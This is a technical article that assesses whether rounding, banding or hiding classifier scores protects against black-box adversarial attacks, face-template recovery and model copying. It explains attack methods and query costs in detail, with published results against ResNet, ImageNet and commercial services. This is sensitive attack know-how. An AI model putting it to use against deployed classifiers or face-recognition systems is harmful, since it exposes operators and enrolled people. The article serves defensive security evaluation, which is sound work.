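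Their attacker can submit template numbers directly instead of photographs, which most attackers of image classifiers can't do. The region a classifier labels "stop" also isn't a sphere, so nobody can calculate its shape from a few hundred points. But the halving procedure works on any output that changes at an edge, including a confidence band.

### What each band gives away

Information theory limits how much an attacker can learn from each answer. If a service reports one of $K$ bands with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the average information per query, beyond what the label provides, is at most

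$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i \le \log_2 K$$

Three bands carry at most 1.58 bits per query, compared with 6.66 bits for the 101 possible values of a two-decimal score. The average reaches 1.58 bits only when all three bands are equally likely. If 99% of the attacker's queries come back as "high" and the rest as "medium", each carries an average of 0.08 bits. An attacker who stays next to the edge between these two bands, where both answers are about equally likely, raises the average to about 1 bit, and Adler's noise has this effect.

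The limit on bits does not give a useful minimum number of queries, because attacks can succeed with a crude estimate of the gradient or with none. Finding the sign of the gradient for all 268,203 pixel values in an Inception v3 input would take at least 169,000 queries with three bands, if the attacker could predict none of the signs and the label never changed. Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries on the same network, though with full scores.

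Bands also give the attacker information that labels don't, since every band edge is an extra boundary in the space of images. An attacker who starts from a stop sign scored at 0.9973 and sees only labels can't detect any progress until the label changes. With bands, the rating drops from "high" to "medium" 63% of the way to that point in the two-class example. The attacker can also locate this edge precisely by blending an image rated "high" with one rated "medium" and halving the interval between them ten times, which narrows it to about a thousandth of its original length. If they know that the edge is at 0.9, they then have an image whose score they know almost exactly, although the service has never returned a number.

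The number of classes determines whether a low band edge helps the attacker. A spam filter with two classes always gives the winning class at least 0.5, so an edge at 0.5 coincides with the label boundary and adds no information. A road-sign classifier with three classes might score an image 0.49 for stop, 0.40 for yield and 0.11 for speed limit. The service would report "stop, low", and the attacker would learn that the top score had fallen below 0.5 before the label changed. With 1,000 classes, the top score can fall far below 0.5 while the label stays the same.

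An attacker could treat "medium" as a wrong label and search for the nearest image that receives it, using methods designed to follow label boundaries. That image would be a useful starting point but not necessarily close to being misclassified. The top score can fall to 0.45 while the remaining 0.55 is spread over hundreds of other classes, leaving the top class far ahead of each of them. A service that refuses to answer when confidence is below some threshold creates the same kind of boundary, even if it never reports confidence.

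The operator can make the band edges harder to exploit by using fewer of them and placing them far below the scores of typical inputs. An attacker would learn of progress later from an edge at 0.6 than from one at 0.9. But an edge at 0.6 would suit users only if their decisions also changed at that score.

### Tests on image classifiers

The only direct experiment on coarse scores and adversarial examples that seems to have appeared in print is a small one by Aithal and Li, in a paper mainly about adding random noise. They claim that rounding scores to four or more levels does not stop attacks. Their argument compares two quantities that a targeted attacker might try to lower. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log F_t(x)$, where $F_t$ is the probability of the target class. The Carlini-Wagner loss, named after the two researchers who introduced it, compares the target with its strongest rival:

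$$f(x) = \log \frac{F_{\max}(x)}{F_t(x)}$$

Aithal and Li accept that coarse rounding stops attacks based on cross-entropy. In these attacks, the attacker shifts the image slightly in opposite directions, divides the target's score for one version by its score for the other, and takes the logarithm. If both scores round to the same number, the logarithm is zero and the attacker measures no slope. They argue that attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss still work because rounding errors, unlike random noise, do not randomly flip the sign of the measured slope.

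The argument fails because an error can be completely predictable and still cancel the slope. If neither $F_{\max}$ nor $F_t$ crosses a rounding edge, the attacker receives the same two numbers before and after the probe, so any loss calculated from them stays the same. In the earlier stop sign example, the slight alteration changed the top two scores from 0.7175 and 0.2388 to 0.7138 and 0.2424. With yield as the target, the exact loss falls from 1.10 to 1.08. If the classifier rounds to one decimal, it returns 0.7 and 0.2 for both images, and the loss is 1.25 each time.

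The proof reaches a different result because it reverses the sign of the rounding error. If the service returns $Q$ instead of $F$, the error is $Q - F$, but the proof uses $F - Q$. Adding this to the true score gives $2F - Q$, which no service would return. For the stop sign, the formula gives a 0.036 fall in the loss, even though the attacker received identical answers. With the correct sign, the rounding error exactly cancels the change.

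The Carlini-Wagner loss has one advantage over cross-entropy, which is that it depends on two scores, so each query has two chances to move a score across a rounding boundary. In a targeted attack, the target class's score may start so low that it rounds to 0.00, and the attacker then gets no guidance from cross-entropy until the rounded score rises. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the attacker can replace the zero with a small constant and still make progress when the rounded score of the highest-scoring other class falls. This helps only once that class's score is near a rounding boundary.

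The experiment supports the claim strongly, perhaps too strongly. Aithal and Li reduced the classifier's outputs from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits, leaving 256, 16 and 4 levels, and ran two targeted attacks.

| Classifier | Attack | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | *ZOO* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | AutoZOOM | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
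| CIFAR-10 | *ZOO* | 97.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

AutoZOOM is a later version of *ZOO* that searches a smaller space of image changes. Its success rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points when the CIFAR-10 classifier's scores were rounded from full precision to four levels. Evenly spaced levels would be a third apart, more than a thousand times the average change the paper reports for a random probe on CIFAR-10. Nearly all probes should therefore have shown no change in the rounded score. Uneven spacing would hardly help, because four levels have only three boundaries for a score to cross.

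The table is even harder to accept as a test of rounded probabilities because, in the same paper, random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 cut the success of *ZOO* on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 20.67%. If the attack depends on differences that small, rounding that removes them should also have weakened it. The paper doesn't explain where or how the rounding took place. The results probably reflect some detail of the implementation, so they are poor evidence about a service that rounds the probabilities it returns.

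Nobody seems to have published a test of two- or three-band outputs against Square Attack or its successors. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) sorts black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees logits, probabilities or a top-k list, and has no category for rounded scores. The defences that Javeri and colleagues review change the model's training, its inputs or its returned scores, mostly with random noise, but none reports bands. This gap matters because bands are easy to introduce and look much safer than precise scores.

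A fair test would need attackers who adapt to the bands. Square Attack with its usual settings might have a low success rate only because it discards every tie. The test should also let the attacker keep ties, make larger changes, average noisy copies and hold the image near the edge of a band. Until someone runs such a test, an operator can be confident only that bands are no safer than labels alone, because an attacker can ignore the bands, and that they reveal no more than the exact scores they are computed from.

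### Lists of top scores

A top-k list leaves out scores instead of making them less precise. Even one exact score reveals a good deal about the margin. If the probabilities of $K$ classes sum to one and the top score is $p_1$, the runner-up can have at most $1 - p_1$ and at least an equal share of what remains. While $p_1$ is above one half, the margin $m$ must therefore satisfy

$$2p_1 - 1 \le m \le p_1 - \frac{1 - p_1}{K - 1}$$

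For the stop sign, a top score of 0.7175 puts the margin between 0.435 and 0.576, and the true margin is 0.479. An untargeted attacker can lower the top score until another class overtakes it. With 1,000 classes, the range is wider, from 0.435 to 0.717, and the top score is a less reliable measure of progress. These limits don't apply to services such as Google Cloud Vision, whose scores did not sum to one when researchers examined them.

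If a classifier returns only its top scores, a targeted attacker's chosen class may not be among them. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by starting with an image of the target class. As Aithal and Li describe it, the attacker then changes this image step by step to resemble the original, using estimated gradients to keep the target class among the returned scores. Aithal and Li report that, with a budget of one million queries to an ImageNet classifier, the success rate was 93.6% for an attacker who saw only the top score and 100% for one who saw all probabilities.

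The attack that used only the top score was more sensitive to noise than the one that used all the probabilities. When Aithal and Li added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the scores, the top-score attack's success rate fell to 21.1%, while the other attack still succeeded 58% of the time. At 0.0001, the rates were 0% and 20%. An operator who returns only the top score might therefore gain more from rounding it than one who returns the full list. This is a guess, because the results come from random noise rather than rounding, and from attacks with standard settings. Attackers can also average rounded scores over varied inputs.

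A ranked list of labels reveals more than a single label, even without scores. A ranked list of five labels out of 1,000 has almost $10^{15}$ possible values, or nearly 50 bits, although the images near any one photograph will produce only a few of them. An attacker can see a boundary wherever the ranking changes. If the target class moves from fifth place to fourth, a targeted attacker knows that its score has passed that of another class, which three confidence bands for the top class might not reveal. Returning a ranking without scores may therefore help this attacker more than returning a single label with a confidence band.

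## Returning only the label

A service that returns only the label gives the attacker no numbers to compare. Suppose the stop sign photograph has a logit margin of 1.1, and an attacker separately tests a hundred small random changes to it. If no change moves the margin by more than 0.05, the service returns "stop" every time. Every slope the attacker calculates is zero, and an attacker running a random search can't tell which changes helped.

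Some images don't need a search, because a fixed pattern such as Square Attack's opening stripes already fools the classifier. For the other images, the attacker needs a different quantity that changes gradually. Many label-only attacks use the distance to the label boundary, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write as

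$$g(v) = \min \{\, r > 0 : F(x + r v) \neq y \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the label the service returns, $y$ is the correct label and $v$ is a vector of length 1. The value $g(v)$ is the distance the attacker must move from the original image $x$ in the direction $v$ before the label changes. The attacker can measure this distance using labels alone, then look for a direction in which it is shorter.

### One boundary attack, step by step

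HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, is a well-known attack of this kind. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier labels as something other than "stop", such as a photograph of a yield sign. This image is far outside the perturbation limit, so the attacker blends it with the stop sign and looks for the blend at which the label changes.

A binary search finds that blend quickly. The table assumes that the label changes when the yield sign makes up 30% of the mixture.

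| Query | Share of yield sign | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yield | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stop | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | yield | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | yield | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval. To locate the boundary to within a fraction $e$ of the original distance, the attacker needs

$$n = \lceil \log_2 (1/e) \rceil$$

queries. For a precision of 1/1,000 that is 10 queries, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A precision of one in a million takes 20.

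The blend is still too far from the original. Where the two photographs differ by the full range of a pixel value, a 30% share changes that value by 0.3, six times a limit of 0.05. But the attacker is now at the boundary, where a small change can alter the label. They add small random changes $\delta u_i$ to the blend $x_b$ and record $\phi_i = 1$ if the label is still wrong and $\phi_i = -1$ if it returns to "stop". The average

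$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i \, u_i$$

points approximately straight into the misclassified region. This is the estimator that score-based attacks use, with each slope reduced to its sign.

In the earlier example with two pixel values, the margin rose with the first value at a rate of 2 and fell with the second at a rate of 1, so the best direction for lowering it is (−2, 1). At the boundary, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) both raise the margin, so both return "stop". The attacker therefore reverses both probes and averages them, which gives (−1, 0). This is the right direction for the first value but gives no information about the second. With exact scores, the same two probes gave the correct direction for both values.

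With many probes, the loss is surprisingly small. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how closely an estimate made from signs matches the true gradient. For $q$ random directions at right angles to each other in an image with $d$ pixel values, the expected squared cosine between the two is

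$$\frac{1}{d} \left( 1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q - 1) \right)$$

With exact slopes it would be $q/d$. For 200 directions, the figure is $127.7/d$ with labels read at the boundary and $200/d$ with exact slopes, so labels achieve about 64% of the exact-slope figure. An attacker can make up the difference with roughly 1.6 times as many probes.

Reaching the boundary and staying there takes more queries. After each estimate, the attacker steps into the misclassified region and runs another binary search towards the original photograph, which usually ends at a closer point on the boundary. They repeat this until the image is within the perturbation limit. With 200 probes and 10 halvings, a round takes 210 queries, so 10,000 queries allow about 47 rounds. If the binary search stops too far from the boundary for the size of the probes, every probe gets the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing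 from that round.

### Building a score from noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2018. An image well inside the target class usually keeps its label when someone adds random noise, while an image near the edge of the class often loses it. The share of noisy copies that receive the target label can therefore replace the missing score:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[ F(x + \delta_i) = y_{adv} \bigr]$$

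The attacker feeds this number into the same gradient estimator they would use with real probabilities. The number is useful only where some copies get the target label and others don't. If none do, the share and its slope are both zero.

Each substitute score takes $n$ queries and is still imprecise. With $n = 100$ copies, its standard error can be as high as 0.05. If one gradient estimate requires 100 of these scores, the attacker needs 10,000 labels for a single step.

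This largely explains why the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues took about 2.7 million queries with the label alone, 234 times as many as with all probabilities visible. When the attacker could also see the top label's score, the factor was 4.3. The factor of 234 is often a fair summary of what hiding scores achieved in 2018, but it depends heavily on the attack method. An attacker who follows the decision boundary doesn't have to estimate each score from many labels.

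### From Boundary Attack to 2026

Boundary Attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, is the oldest of the well-known boundary methods. The attacker starts from a misclassified image and alternates random steps along the boundary with small steps towards the original image. Xu and colleagues attribute the large number of queries it needs to this randomness, since the attacker makes almost no use of earlier answers. HopSkipJump reduced the number of queries by estimating a direction before each move.

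RayS, from the same year as HopSkipJump, does not use a gradient. Successful attacks with a per-pixel limit often change every pixel value by the maximum, either up or down, so the attacker searches only directions made of +1s and −1s. They start with +1 for every value and use binary search to measure the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. Next, they reverse the sign for half of the values and keep the reversal if the boundary is closer. After trying both halves, they move on to quarters, eighths and smaller groups. As in random search, the attacker keeps only changes that bring an improvement, but RayS measures improvement by distance instead of margin and tries the changes in a fixed order.

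Measuring the distance for every proposal takes many queries. ADBA, a later attack, instead tests two proposals at the shortest distance found so far. If neither changes the label, the attacker discards both after two queries. If only one does, the attacker keeps it. A longer comparison is needed only if both do.

Liu and colleagues improve on ADBA with DPAttack. The attacker starts with a pattern of raised and lowered patches instead of raising every pixel value, and generates this pattern from the photograph's spatial frequencies without using any queries. The attacker then reverses whole runs of neighbouring values that were changed in the same direction, because splitting a run often produces changes that cancel each other out.

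The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target and a limit of 0.05. TtBA is a recent attack that estimates the boundary's direction, as HopSkipJump does. The last column gives the median number of queries that successful attacks used, out of a budget of 1,000.

| Label-only attack | Success within 100 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Median queries |
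|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 150 |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 404 |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 226 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 97 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 36 |

Small differences in this table mean little because there is some random variation between runs. HopSkipJump's success rate, for example, was 23.0% with 3,000 queries and 21.0% with 5,000. Liu and colleagues were also testing their own attack against its rivals, but RayS, which they did not invent, fooled the network on every image within 5,000 queries. In 2023, Suya and colleagues had put the best label-only attack at about 20% success within 10,000 queries, which is now far too low for attacks in which any wrong label will do.

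A version of DPAttack with fixed settings succeeded on 37% of the photographs within 10 queries. The attacker can learn very little from 10 labels, so most of this success must come from the starting pattern. Hiding information about the classifier's answers does not protect images if a well-chosen starting pattern is already enough to make the classifier mislabel them.

DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. Liu and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 queries on these services, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds.

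### Targeted attacks still take thousands of queries

An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has a harder task. RayS doesn't work in this setting, and the attacker has to start from an image of the target class, which usually looks nothing like the original.

Xu and colleagues compared label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v4 as the target. They limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. An attack counted as successful if the overall change was below $\sqrt{0.001 \times d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For this network the limit is 16.4, a typical change of about 0.03 per pixel value. The table shows the average size of the overall change after a given number of queries.

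| Label-only attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 17.23 | 12.32 |

Xu and colleagues designed the attacks in the last two rows. ARS-OPT-S carries momentum from one step to the next, so that one poor estimate doesn't send the search off course. It also draws its probes from a smaller set of coarse patterns. PARS-OPT also uses substitute models for guidance.

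HopSkipJump's average targeted result was still above the success limit after 20,000 queries, while ARS-OPT-S's fell below it at 10,000. The targeted attacks of 2018 took a similar number, 11,550, with every probability visible, although the networks and limits differ. Label-only attacks now need roughly as many queries as the first efficient score-based attacks did eight years earlier.

Attacks with smaller query budgets are also improving. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses the edges in an image to speed up the early stage of the attack, and reports beating HopSkipJump and several later methods with fewer than 1,000 queries. *GuidedRay* (2026) is a newer targeted attack.

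### Scores against labels on the same network

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands, and concluded that label-only attacks were a limited threat. To test this, a comparison has to use the same network and perturbation limit for both kinds of attack, because changing either can affect query counts more than hiding the scores does.

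In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2024), Hong, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same networks. Their CIFAR-10 network had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by training it on them. It classified 80.9% of unaltered images correctly, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. Their ImageNet network had no such training and classified 67.9% correctly. A detector monitored the queries in the ImageNet test but evidently didn't block them, since Square Attack still reduced accuracy to zero. The table covers eight of the twelve attacks with a per-pixel limit. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack and the number of queries.

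| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Scores | 4.4%, 439 queries | 0.5%, 126 queries |
| Square Attack | Scores | 5.7%, 854 queries | 0.0%, 14 queries |
| Bandits | Scores | 10.2%, 1,601 queries | 1.9%, 25 queries |
| NES | Scores | 27.4%, 1,474 queries | 7.0%, 337 queries |
| RayS | Label | 7.3%, 721 queries | 4.2%, 260 queries |
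| SignFlip | Label | 24.4%, 2,240 queries | 4.4%, 148 queries |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 36.5%, 2,149 queries | 35.6%, 212 queries |
| Sign-OPT | Label | 69.3%, 832 queries | 55.9%, 570 queries |

On the ImageNet network, the best label-only attacks took 10 to 20 times as many queries as Square Attack and left slightly more images correctly classified. On the adversarially trained network, hiding the scores hardly hindered an attacker who used RayS, which took fewer queries than Square Attack and left accuracy only 1.6 percentage points higher. However, the perturbation limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the gap might be wider with a tighter limit.

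The choice of label-only attack mattered much more. RayS reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 7.3%, while Sign-OPT left it at 69.3%. HopSkipJump did badly in this test, but it cut a second CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 59.2% to 5.1% when Hong and colleagues instead limited the overall size of the change to 5. An operator who tested a label-only service with an attack unsuited to the limit would greatly overestimate the service's protection.

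A comparison across papers suggests the gap has narrowed further since then. In the ResNet-50 test by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack with full scores succeeded on 99.47% of photographs with an average of 134 queries. With the same architecture, limit and budget but only labels, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% with an average of 131. The two teams may have used different copies of the network, and they didn't attack the same photographs, so the similarity of the results could be partly luck. Square Attack's original median on ResNet-50 was also lower than DPAttack's, at 11 queries against 36.

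The claim that attacks need dozens of queries when they see scores but thousands when they see only labels is therefore out of date for untargeted attacks with a per-pixel limit. Even RayS, a label-only attack that was two years old when Chen and colleagues made the claim, needs only hundreds of queries on an ordinary ImageNet network. For targeted attacks, an attacker who sees only labels should still expect to need thousands.

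### Substitute models

None of these figures apply to a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on a substitute model, whose outputs the target's operator doesn't control. A single label from the target is enough to show whether the finished example works, and an attacker who doesn't need confirmation can skip even that query.

An attacker whose example fails to transfer can still use the substitute to guide a label-only search. In PARS-OPT, the attacker finds the substitute's boundary along the current direction and calculates how the substitute's margin changes there. This gives a likely direction of improvement without querying the target. The attacker then uses a few queries to check how well that direction works on the target, and uses random probes to refine it.

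Xu and colleagues tested this on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With 2,000 queries, the untargeted attack succeeded on 16.2% of images without a substitute model and on 48.7% with two. With 10,000 queries, the rates were 30.7% and 78.8%. Adding two substitutes to the 2,000-query attack raised its success rate more than making five times as many queries did.

Liu and colleagues warn that methods guided by a substitute model become much less effective when the substitute and target have different architectures or come from different domains. The results from Xu and colleagues partly support this. Against a transformer, guidance from a conventional ResNet-50 reduced the average change after 2,000 queries from 41.91 to 29.26. Adding a second substitute, also a type of transformer, reduced it to 12.73. Good substitutes are easy to find for everyday photographs but harder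 to find for a company's private fraud data, although an attacker may be able to train one on the target's labels.

Substitutes also became less useful as targeted attacks went on. In the Inception-v4 test, PARS-OPT with two substitutes was well ahead of ARS-OPT-S after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000. This may be partly because ARS-OPT-S searches a smaller space. A substitute's guidance probably also becomes less reliable late in an attack, when small differences between its decision boundary and the target's matter more.

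### Templates recovered from accept-or-reject answers

Face-recognition systems that return only "accept" or "reject" are label-only services with two classes. Rahimi and colleagues showed that if such a system measures the straight-line distance between templates, an attacker can recover a person's template from about 11,260 of these answers. With exact scores, the attacker needs 513.

The same researchers have since extended it to systems that compare the angle between templates and reduced its cost. In the new paper, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, treat the accepted templates as a cone around the enrolled one. The attacker finds an accepted template, rotates it far enough in a random direction to leave the cone, and searches by halving for the point where the answer changes. Each such point $q$ gives an equation for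 the unknown template $f$:

$$q \cdot f = T$$

Here $T$ is the similarity at which the system accepts a match. A template of 512 numbers needs 512 equations. With 20 halvings for each equation and 1,000 attempts to find the first accepted template, the total is 11,240 attempts.

Rahimi and colleagues tested both versions with two face-recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. They attacked the templates of 300 people from each of two public photo collections, with the systems set to accept either 1% or 0.1% of impostors. Depending on the setting, they recovered 97.6% to 100% of templates to within 1% of the acceptance threshold. Averaging the accepted faces, with the same number of attempts, reached that precision for at most 4% of people.

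To reduce the number of attempts, they used the fact that a template has to belong to a plausible face. They took a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on photographs of faces. Such a model generates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, they calculated the template of the emerging face and adjusted the image to fit the equations they had already collected. This method needs far fewer equations, which cut the number of attempts from more than 10,000 to about 2,000.

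Attackers who see scores can also use knowledge of how real templates vary. Rahimi and colleagues recovered a template from about 50 scores by querying along the directions in which real templates vary most. Fifty equations can't determine 512 unrelated numbers, so this works only if real templates vary mainly in a few dozen directions. Hiding the score now means this attacker needs about 40 times as many queries.

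Most of that factor comes from the binary search, which takes roughly 20 halvings to find what a single score would have revealed. When the attacker could not choose which templates to submit, the diffusion method needed about 90 scores. The 2,000 accept-or-reject answers are about 22 times that number, the same ratio as in the earlier paper.

A recovered template isn't always enough to impersonate someone elsewhere. The face images that Rahimi and colleagues generated in the earlier paper passed at least 99% of the time when the system had enrolled the same photograph and used the same network. The rate was between 77.3% and 99.3% when the system had enrolled a different photograph of the person, and between 33.6% and 80% when it also used a different network.

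The attacker also needs more access than most users have. They must be able to submit templates directly and run the system's own network on photographs of their choice. The researchers did not test the attack against a system that looks for suspicious sequences of attempts. A strict limit on attempts would probably stop the attack early, since finding the first accepted template takes 100 attempts on average when the system accepts 1% of impostors, and 1,000 when it accepts 0.1%.

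### When the extra queries matter

Requiring more queries is a weaker deterrent when each query costs little. At Clarifai's old rate, the 2018 label-only attack would cost about $6,500, but a targeted attack with 10,000 queries would cost $24, and DPAttack's median of 36 queries would cost less than 10 cents. The last two sums would deter few attackers with anything to gain.

Time can be a stronger deterrent. At one query per second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours, while 2.7 million take 31 days. An attacker who must present a printed sign to a camera, or a face to a door, may manage only a few attempts per minute and attract attention. If the attacker runs the classifier on their own hardware, hiding the scores mainly adds computing time.

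Hiding the scores is most useful when it makes an attack need more queries than the operator allows. If the operator blocks an account after 1,000 queries on similar images, a targeted attacker with full scores might still succeed, while one who sees only labels usually won't. The same limit would do little against untargeted attacks, since RayS succeeded on 89.5% of photographs within 1,000 queries. Even with a limit of 20, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5%. The operator would also have to recognise that the queries belong together, which attackers can make difficult by varying them or spreading them over many accounts.

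## Model copying, membership inference and inversion when scores are hidden

Precise scores help attackers find inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and they also help attackers who want to copy the model or learn about its training data. In model copying, also known as extraction or stealing, the attacker builds a model that gives the same answers as the target. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training data for a class looked like.

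### Solving for a model's weights

Copying is easiest when the target is a logistic regression, a simple and widely used two-class model. It multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ (the bias) and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot x + \beta))}$$

Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step:

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

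The attacker chose $x$, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and the bias. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for them, provided that the equations are linearly independent.

A hypothetical spam filter has two features. The first is 1 if the email contains a link, and the second is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book.

| Input | Probability of spam | Log of $p/(1-p)$ | Equation |
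|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | $\beta = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | $w_1 + \beta = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -1.5$ |

The weights are 2 and −0.5 and the bias is −1. The attacker can now calculate that an email with both features has a spam probability of 0.62, without querying the service.

If the service rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The same equations then give weights of 1.69 and −0.54 and a bias of −0.85. The copy therefore gives the fourth email a probability of 0.58, which is slightly wrong but still produces the right label. Further queries would improve the estimate because rounding errors on varied inputs tend to average out.

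In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ran this attack on logistic regressions for a range of public datasets. It took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also trained a digit classifier on Amazon's commercial service and then copied it with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents.

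With labels alone, the attacker can search for points where the label changes. For the spam filter, if the service accepts fractional inputs, a binary search between (0, 0) and (1, 0) finds the boundary at (0.5, 0), which gives the equation $0.5 w_1 + \beta = 0$. Enough of these points determine the boundary but not the probabilities, because doubling every weight and the bias would change the probabilities without changing any label.

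Alternatively, the attacker can train a copy on the target's labels, query the target on the points the copy is least certain about, and retrain. The table compares the average number of queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed with and without scores.

| Target model | With precise scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, exact copy | 827 for over 99% agreement; 2,050 for the boundary search |
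| Softmax regression, three or more classes | 260, exact copy | 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Network with one small hidden layer | 5,410 for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for about 99% agreement |

Hiding the scores is often said to multiply the number of queries needed to copy a model by 50 to 100. That range fits the boundary search and the softmax models, but the factor is only 20 for an attacker who accepts 99% agreement on a two-class model. For softmax models, the factor could be larger than 100, because an attacker who sees the scores may need fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues used. They fitted the copy numerically, with as many queries as the model had parameters. But the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is also linear in the weights, so $d + 1$ exact answers should be enough for these models too.

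Rounding the scores weakened the attack much less than hiding them did. On the softmax models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than the label-only attack.

Rounding affected attacks on decision trees differently. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to an endpoint, or leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. The attacker uses the score to identify the leaf, changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score. Rounding can give several leaves the same score, which hides the test that separates them. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but on two trees the attack worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimals.

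### Recovering a neural network's parameters from labels

A separate line of research has produced attacks that recover a network's parameters as if they were a cipher's secret key. These attacks work on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The boundary between labels in such a network is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who locates many of these bends can work out the weights of the neurons that cause them.

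*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first cryptanalytic extraction attack that needs only labels and can, in theory, recover a network with the same behaviour, but its running time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time and reported extracting nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons.

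That result is less alarming than it sounds, because one step of the tests on trained networks read the target's internal values, which an outsider can't see. The step determines on which side of each bend the neuron is active. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out this limitation in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They replaced the step with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected, so it usually needs no further queries.

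With this change, Ito and colleagues ran what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks of this type. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than images. The attacker must know the network's architecture and be able to submit any real-valued input, and the target must compute with high precision. A commercial service that accepts ordinary image files and runs a large network meets few of these conditions.

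Rounding has been no more durable here. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a study in which rounding disrupted the original score-based attack, but an adapted version with larger probes still recovered the models.

### Copying a large network's behaviour

Most attackers don't need the original parameters. They can collect unlabelled images, have the target classify them, and train their own network on the outputs. A full list of scores is better training data than a label because it shows which other classes are similar according to the target.

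*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse such a copy becomes when the target rounds or hides its scores. The attacker submitted 50,000 public images and gave the copy the same network architecture as the target. The attacker tried seven ways of training the copy, including several that try to undo the defence. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy for each form of output. CUB200 is a benchmark of 200 bird species, and Caltech256 covers 256 kinds of object.

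| Benchmark | Target's own accuracy | Full scores | One decimal | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 81.76% | 75.81% |
| CUB200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 66.33% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 64.83% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 87.37% | 86.16% |

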